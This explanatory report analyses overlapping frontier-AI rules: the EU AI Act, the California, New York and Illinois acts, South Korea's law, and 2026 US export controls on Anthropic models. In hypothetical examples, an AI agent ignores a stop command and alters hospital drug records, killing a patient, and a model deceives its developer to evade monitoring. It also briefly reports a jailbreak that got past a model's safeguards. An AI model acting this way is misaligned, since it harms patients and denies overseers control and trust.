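# Overlapping licensing regimes and the safety incentives of frontier AI developers

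## What counts as a licence, and how obligations stack

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When such a company releases a new model, it answers to several authorities that did not design their rules together. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. The European Union has its AI Act, medical and financial regulators apply their own rules to AI products in their fields, and governments can restrict exports.

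When several authorities regulate the same model, a developer may build to the strictest rule, or it may arrange where or how it works so that a weaker rule, or a weaker supervisor, applies. The second course is called regulatory arbitrage. Both occur in other technology markets, and Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give an example of each in *AI regulation*. After the EU made USB-C charging ports compulsory, Apple put them in its new iPhones worldwide, although it could have kept its own connector elsewhere. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected it, and then offered the service to Europeans too. A second version of a phone is expensive to make, while books can be scanned almost anywhere. Frontier AI resembles both cases, because a developer can train a model far from its users, but training a separate model for each market would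 cost a great deal.

Few of the rules on frontier models require anyone's permission, although people often talk about "licensing" AI.

### From disclosure to permission

Governments have five main tools, listed here from the lightest to the heaviest.

1. Disclosure: the developer must publish information, and outsiders judge it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large frontier developers to publish safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Outside AI, US securities law requires listed companies to publish annual and quarterly financial reports.
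2. Registration: the developer must put itself on an official list. Under the same New York act, a large developer must file a statement of its identity and ownership with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that developers must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. US arms makers likewise register with the State Department.
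3. Notification: the developer must tell an authority when a particular event happens. New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. European data protection law gives companies the same 72 hours to report a breach of personal data.
4. Mandatory audit: an outsider must check the developer's compliance. Illinois passed the first state law of this kind for frontier AI in July 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a yearly audit by an independent third party. Listed companies have long had to hire outside auditors for their accounts.
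5. Prior approval: the developer must wait for an official yes. None of the three state laws requires this for a frontier model, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for many medical devices, and it had approved 950 that use AI by August 2024. A vaccine maker must submit its studies and draft labelling to the same agency and wait for the review, sometimes with an inspection of the manufacturer.

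The word "licence" properly applies only from the fifth step. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, define licensing as authorising an activity that the law otherwise prohibits. A practical test is whether a company that has filed may go ahead if the authority never replies. If it may, the requirement is a registration rather than a licence. By this test New York's statement is a registration, even though the developer must file it before going ahead.

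A rule can work as a licence without being called one. Guha and colleagues point out that US pesticide "registration" works as a licence, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it. Voluntary review can also become de facto licensing if companies in practice wait for official approval that no law requires. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government review of frontier models before release, and a Hoover Institution paper notes that the order forbids anyone to read it as mandatory licensing. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the review of his company's Astra model was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it".

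### How a rule reaches a developer

A horizontal rule applies to a technology whatever people use it for. The AI Act and the three state laws are mainly horizontal. A sectoral rule applies to one field of use, such as medicine. A general-purpose model can fall under both, though the sectoral duty often applies to whoever sells the finished product, who may be the developer's customer.

Whether either kind of rule binds a company depends on the company's connection to the territory, which lawyers sometimes call a hook. Four kinds of hook matter for AI.

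The oldest basis for jurisdiction is the place where the company is based. A US appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires US-based companies to hand over data under a valid warrant, wherever they store it.

A rule can also apply to a company because of where its users are. The AI Act covers providers anywhere in the world if their systems affect the EU market, and competition authorities have long pursued foreign cartels that raise domestic prices.

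Obligations may also depend on where a model is trained. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU. Until this is settled, developers have a reason to avoid training in the EU.

Finally, a licence requirement can depend on where a developer sends a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Export law can treat sending this file, or even publishing it, like shipping goods. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a precedent from encryption. US arms export law imposed a licence requirement on Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption algorithm as an academic project. He sued on free-speech grounds and a district court agreed with him, but the constitutional status of software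 remains unsettled.

New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it can apply because of where a model is built or where it is used. Which of these a law relies on largely determines how much room there is for regulatory arbitrage. A company can avoid a rule based on where computing happens by moving the computing, but to avoid a rule based on where users are, it has to stop serving those users.

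Imagine a Californian company that trains a model in Texas. It opens the model to paying users in New York and the EU, sells US hospitals a version that reads scans, and wants to copy the weights to a data centre in a country for which, let us suppose, Washington requires an export licence. Four rules then apply:

| Rule | Hook | What the company must do | Must it wait for a yes? |
|---|---|---|---|
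| New York's RAISE Act | Operation in the state | File a disclosure statement (registration) | No |
| EU AI Act | Users in the EU | Adopt a copyright policy, among other duties | No |
| US medical device law | Hospital customers in the US | Submit evidence on the device (licence) | Yes |
| US export control | Destination of the weights | Apply to export (licence) | Yes |

Two of the four rules are licences, but neither stops the company from serving New York on the first day. The FDA's review delays only the hospital product, and the export licence delays only the foreign copy. The rules apply to different parts of the release, so the company can postpone or drop the part whose rule it finds too burdensome and go ahead with the rest.

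### Three kinds of overlap

Companies that complain of a "patchwork" of AI laws may have quite different problems in mind.

Overlap is duplicate when two authorities impose the same duty. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act as modelled substantially on California's and New York's laws, with many of the same core obligations. The second and third filings take staff time and probably add little safety. They also give a developer little reason to move. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states and nationwide.

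In cumulative overlap, the duties differ and add up. The Illinois audit, required from 2028, adds to everything California and New York require. Such rules can raise the safety floor, the lowest level of safety measures that a developer may lawfully apply in a given market. They may also raise it outside the state, because a developer with one set of safety procedures for the whole company will find it hard to have only the Illinois part audited.

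Conflicting overlap is the rarest kind and the worst, because obeying one rule means breaking another. For example, a foreign regulator might require a model's weights for testing while the developer's own government forbids their export. Extra compliance work can't resolve the conflict, so the developer has to leave the foreign market, offer a different model there, or persuade one of the governments to give way.

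### The 2023 proposals to license frontier AI

The idea of a true licence for frontier models reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He asked for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*), with the power to revoke licences. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also told the Senate that a licensing regime was needed (Salvador, *Certified Safe*, 2024). Senators Blumenthal and Hawley then proposed an independent body that would license companies on condition that they managed risks, tested models before deployment and reported incidents.

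Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the fullest argument for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), a paper by 24 people from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They base it on three features of frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly. Unlike a fine, a licence applies before any harm occurs, as in aviation, banking and drug manufacture. A developer would get a licence to deploy a model widely if it showed that it met set safety standards.

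Anderljung and colleagues also considered requiring a licence to develop a model. Thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally, and some models may never go on sale, so a check at deployment could come too late. The conditions might include security against theft and a risk assessment before each large training run. There are precedents for control this early. The United States requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and it makes most holders of certain dangerous pathogens register and accept inspections. But Anderljung and colleagues reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warn that applying it to the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that a regulator short of expertise may end up serving the industry.

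Critics thought those concessions were fatal. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and that falling costs would soon put any given capability within reach of too many people to police. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to the same performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and estimated that Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, had cost less than a million dollars to train. They thought licensing would delay the risks by a few years at most, and only by concentrating the industry in a handful of companies.

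The cost argument is strong against a threshold fixed at one level of capability, but weaker against one that rises with the frontier, because the number of companies it covers stays small. However, a rising threshold stops controlling dangerous capabilities as soon as newer models overtake them. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a few years' delay is worthwhile, which depends on what defenders could do in that time.

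Guha and colleagues raised the more practical difficulty that safety tests work best when they imitate real use, as crash tests do, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate. Developers also update their models often, and a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new application. The FDA has begun to let one approval cover some planned changes to a device, but a frontier model changes in more ways than software that reads medical scans. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, likewise doubted that drug-style approval would fit frontier AI if governments applied it simplistically. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* repeats the worry about incumbents in opposing the government vetting of 2026, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the costs of a review far more easily than a start-up can.

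Congress never passed a licensing law. States have passed laws with less strict requirements, and some academic interest has also shifted to measures short of licensing. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, for example, Hadfield (2026) argues for registering frontier models.

### Why compare AI with crypto

Frontier AI has few true licences, so there is little evidence of how developers respond to them. There is more evidence from crypto-asset regulation. Like AI developers, crypto firms own little that ties them to one place, serve customers across borders over the internet, and have regulators who are working with new rules. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a firm needs a licence from only one national authority to serve the whole Union. The United States has many licences and no single rulebook. Researchers can examine where crypto firms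 applied, which markets they left, and whether a lenient authority attracted more of them.

The comparison is weakest on mobility and on who is harmed. A crypto exchange can change its legal home with some paperwork and a small office. Frontier training needs data centres and large numbers of scarce chips, most of which come from one Taiwanese manufacturer. Crypto experience may therefore exaggerate how easily an AI developer could move its training, though it is a better guide to where a developer chooses to offer a finished model. There are also few frontier developers, so a supervisor can know each of them by name, and one company's decision can look like a trend.

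A deeper difference is who bears the harm. When a crypto exchange fails, the losses fall mainly on its customers, who have a reason to prefer a firm with a respected licence. The worst harms from a frontier model could fall on people who never used it. A version of the Illinois bill published by the state's General Assembly defines catastrophic risk by an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Customers have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers. A crypto firm may seek a strict licence because it attracts business, but an AI developer cannot count on the same reward.

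## What the general AI laws require of frontier developers

Five cross-sector laws set most of a frontier developer's general safety duties: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, and the acts of California, New York and Illinois. All five require a developer to look for severe risks in its own models and have some process for managing those risks. The laws differ in which models they cover, who sees the developer's documents, whether an outsider checks them, and what the penalties are for a breach.

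Not all of these laws apply yet. The EU's duties for the most advanced models began on 2 August 2025. California's act, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), and South Korea's followed three weeks later. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

All five laws first filter models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer knows roughly how much computing it plans to buy, whereas nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York and Illinois use the same figure. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

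Most of the duties in the state laws apply only to a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York originally defined large developers by compute but switched to revenue in its 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

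The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Far more models fall under lighter EU duties, such as technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that the Commission's guideline for these duties is 10²³ operations and an ability to generate language.

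A start-up with revenue of $50 million that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations must meet the full set of EU duties but has no duties under the three state acts. If its next model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the state acts will also require a short report at release and a report of any critical incident, but none of them sets a civil penalty for a smaller developer that fails to deliver either report.

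Fixed thresholds go out of date as training becomes more efficient. The Commission can change the EU thresholds by delegated act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover as one of the choices California still faces.

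### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's central concept is systemic risk, which is defined broadly. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers damage to people's health, security or basic rights, and even harm to society in general. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the compute threshold or will meet it. The notification can come well before release, but it isn't a licence application because the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer.

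Article 55 then sets four continuing duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (as quoted by Mishcon de Reya) to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

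The law states those duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and most of the relevant companies have signed. Until the EU has a formal technical standard, signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, while a company that has not signed must show compliance in some other way. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already contains this division.

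Under the safety and security chapter, a developer works through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. The framework sets out in advance which levels of risk the developer will accept.
2. For each model it examines at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.
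3. It brings in independent outside evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its own framework. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. It sends the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later.

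The fourth step is the closest the Code comes to a check before release, but the developer decides whether to release the model. The AI Office reads the report but doesn't have to approve it. The Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders see less than the regulator does.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office may demand information and access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase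 Begins* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The power to have a model withdrawn matters more to a developer than most fines. It resembles the power to revoke a licence, except that the developer never had to apply for one. It is uncertain how often the AI Office will use this power. The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers when those aren't enough. The office may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

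In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but left the duties of frontier developers unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Omnibus neither suspends nor defers the obligations for general-purpose models. It did delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

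The Omnibus removed one layer of supervision for companies that build both a model and the product that runs on it, such as a chatbot. The AI Office alone now supervises these products, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists exceptions that stay with national authorities, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. A developer that sells its own chatbot across Europe therefore deals mainly with one AI supervisor, while a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may deal with several.

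### What California, New York and Illinois require

New York and Illinois took over so much of California's wording that one description covers most of the three acts.

A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased weights against theft, and the risk from models it uses only internally. Catastrophic risk is much narrower than the EU's systemic risk. The harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it must result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

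The acts leave each developer to set its own safety thresholds, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. The acts contain some protection against that. A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. New York also requires more precision than California and Illinois. Its law says the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while the other two require a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic.

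Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains mostly basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can include the report in the system card, the technical document that big companies already publish with their models. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

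Some of the most dangerous models may never go on sale, so each state also requires large developers to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The summaries are confidential and go to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency.

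Only Illinois requires an audit, starting in 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

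The audit tests whether the company kept its commitments, not whether the model is safe, so a company that follows a weak framework to the letter could still get a clean report. Even so, a company has a stronger reason to keep its commitments if it expects an outsider to read its internal records. According to MultiState, New York's legislators also considered audits but dropped them from the final act, along with protection for whistleblowers. Senator Andrew Gounardes has introduced a further bill, published by the New York State Senate, that would add third-party verification.

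California and Illinois give whistleblowers more protection. Developers there may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the state's act, and large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports. In California, once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. For a regulator with few technical staff, these employees may be the best source of information about what a company actually does.

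Most of the Illinois act applies from January 2027, but its framework requirement takes effect a year later, according to a Wilson Sonsini note. The release reports due from 2027 must still summarise assessments made under that framework. A developer will presumably use the framework it already keeps for California.

### Why none of the three is a licence

None of the three state laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, and no official has to read it before the model is released.

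A large developer must have a current registration statement to operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The amended New York text (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the statement to give only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly) requires the same details every year. Neither statement covers how the model performs, and neither act lets officials reject a statement because they consider a model dangerous.

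The penalty for not filing is also more like a late fee than a ban. It is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to file. New York's office can add reporting or publication requirements by rule, but it would take a new law to turn the filing into a licence.

The state acts also don't give regulators the EU's power to have a model withdrawn. Their main sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. The EU's maximum fine for a company with turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, several hundred times as much.

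### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country. Like the other laws in this section, the act doesn't require a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

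### The laws side by side

The table compares the duties of a large frontier developer. The date under each name is the day on which its duties begin.

| | EU (2 Aug 2025) | California (1 Jan 2026) | New York (1 Jan 2027) | Illinois (1 Jan 2027) | South Korea (22 Jan 2026) | Kind of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | As California | As California | 10²⁶ operations | Cumulative: the EU adds smaller models |
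| Safety framework | To the AI Office; public summary if needed | Published | Published, in detail | Published, from 2028 | Risk-management system | Duplicate |
| Report at release | Model report to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published, machine-readable summaries | Results to the ministry | Duplicate |
| Internal-use summary | No separate filing | Every 3 months | Every 3 months | Every 3 months | None | Duplicate |
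| Notification or registration | Notify within 2 weeks of meeting the threshold | None | Statement every 2 years | Statement every year | Local representative for large foreign firms | Duplicate |
| Outside check | Evaluators, under the Code, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit, from 2028 | None required | Cumulative |
| Incident report | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No fixed deadline | Cumulative |
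| Enforcer | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for registration | Attorney general; Emergency Management Agency for registration | Ministry of Science and ICT | Cumulative |
| Maximum penalty | €15m or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 30m won | Cumulative |

A duplicate row means that one piece of work can satisfy all of the texts with small changes, even if they aren't identical. A developer could write a single safety framework in the detail that New York requires, add the EU's fourth risk, harmful manipulation, and use the framework everywhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as the centre of an emerging consensus, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. If those bills pass in similar form, the extra work for each new state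 should be mostly clerical.

The outside checks are cumulative because an evaluator under the EU's Code tests the model, while the Illinois auditor examines the company. A developer that passes one check can still fail the other. Penalties also add up, but less usefully, since a company that violates a framework it uses in three states could face a penalty claim from each state's attorney general for the same lapse.

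No row contains conflicting duties. All three state acts make their duties "cumulative with any other duties" under other law, and a developer can meet the strictest version of each row without breaking another. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and California and Illinois bar their cities from adding rules on frontier models. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law, but not to comply with foreign law. If another country forbade a company to publish something that California requires it to publish, the company would have to justify the redaction on one of the listed grounds. That will usually be possible, but this is where a real conflict among these laws is most likely.

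### One incident, several reports

Suppose a large developer sells the same model in all these places, and an AI agent running on it in a Lyon hospital ignores a command to stop. The agent alters the drug records and a patient dies. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer learns enough to connect the death to its model.

In all three states a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. None of the acts defines loss of control, so the company's lawyers could argue that the hospital had simply set up the agent badly. Assume that they don't. It makes no difference that the patient died in France, because the definitions don't limit where the harm takes place. The AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", which includes any death to which the AI system directly or indirectly leads. The developer then has these deadlines:

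- Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m.: if the agent still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. All three states set this 24-hour limit.
- Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.: it must report to the new office in New York, and to both the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
- Thursday 11 March: it must report to the AI Office if it has signed the Code, which allows ten days for a death. It may have to tell national authorities as well. A company that hasn't signed has only the words "without undue delay" to go by.
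- Tuesday 16 March: it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

South Korea's act requires the company to have a system for responding to the incident, but sets no deadline for reporting it.

The state reports are easy to combine because each needs the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and a short, plain description. Once the developer has written one for New York, it has little reason to wait another twelve days to send California its copy, so it will probably file all three by the shortest deadline.

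The laws' definitions cause more trouble than their deadlines. Suppose criminals use a developer's model to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The AI Act's definition probably covers this, since the model indirectly led to the death. The state definitions probably don't, because nobody stole the weights, the developer didn't lose control of the model, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

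Conversely, suppose a model deceives its developer to get around the company's monitoring, outside any test, and nobody is hurt. If the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to all three states. But the AI Act's definition of an incident depends on harm, so the developer may not have to file an incident report with the AI Office.

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach of this kind. Under the state acts, a theft is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer could have its best model stolen and owe no incident report to any of the three states, even under New York's 72-hour rule.

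## Government control over release and export

None of the five general AI laws makes a frontier developer wait for permission to release a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further, using export law to force two Anthropic models off the market. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Federal officials then asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, and in August they completed a review process whose rules they have kept secret. Critics call this de facto licensing, while the White House says no company needs its permission.

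### The executive order of 2 June

The dispute began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes voluntary agreements that already gave the government early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some officials wanted more, and according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, a draft order proposed a mandatory 90-day review. Trump rejected the draft on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead, the article reports.

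On 2 June he signed a much lighter version, Executive Order 14409. Its text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a process with four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of cyber capabilities.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
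3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the period as ending with the public release.

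A developer can predict its model's training compute but not its score on a classified test, so only the government can tell the developer whether the order covers the model.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause doesn't stop agencies from using powers they already have, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company can't sue officials for ignoring the clause.

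### The export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners and Fable 5, a version of the same model with much stronger safeguards, to everyone.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.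 For foreign users this was a licence requirement in the strict sense. Americans also lost access, although no law required permission to serve them.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send privately to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The department regularly sends such letters to semiconductor exporters about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal bases: a regulation on exports that could serve foreign military intelligence, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. According to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign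 military intelligence*, the letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The letter did not set out the evidence for that risk.

These rules probably do not apply to an online chatbot. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights. The Commerce Department has long classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The rule on foreigners inside the country also excludes compiled software, although an engineer can, with much effort, work back from it to the source code.

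Commerce could reply that access does give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can put a vast number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay describes the order's legal basis as novel and uncertain. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. If access counts as an export, the control depends on who the user is, so a US developer can't escape it by moving its servers or keeping the weights in the United States.

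The two sides also disagree about what went wrong. Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, which Anthropic denies. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique exposed software flaws that several weaker models could also find. In one case Fable wrote code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

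Anthropic adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw the model. But the government may have known more than it told the company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

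Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that cleared Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. After the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could use Mythos 5.

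In exchange for Commerce lifting the licence requirement, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Commerce may reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or if "circumstances change".

### OpenAI's limited preview

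OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar review without a legal order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Both offices advise the president, and neither can block a product on its own authority. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

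OpenAI agreed and began the preview the next day. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive calling the talks a "collaborative back and forth".

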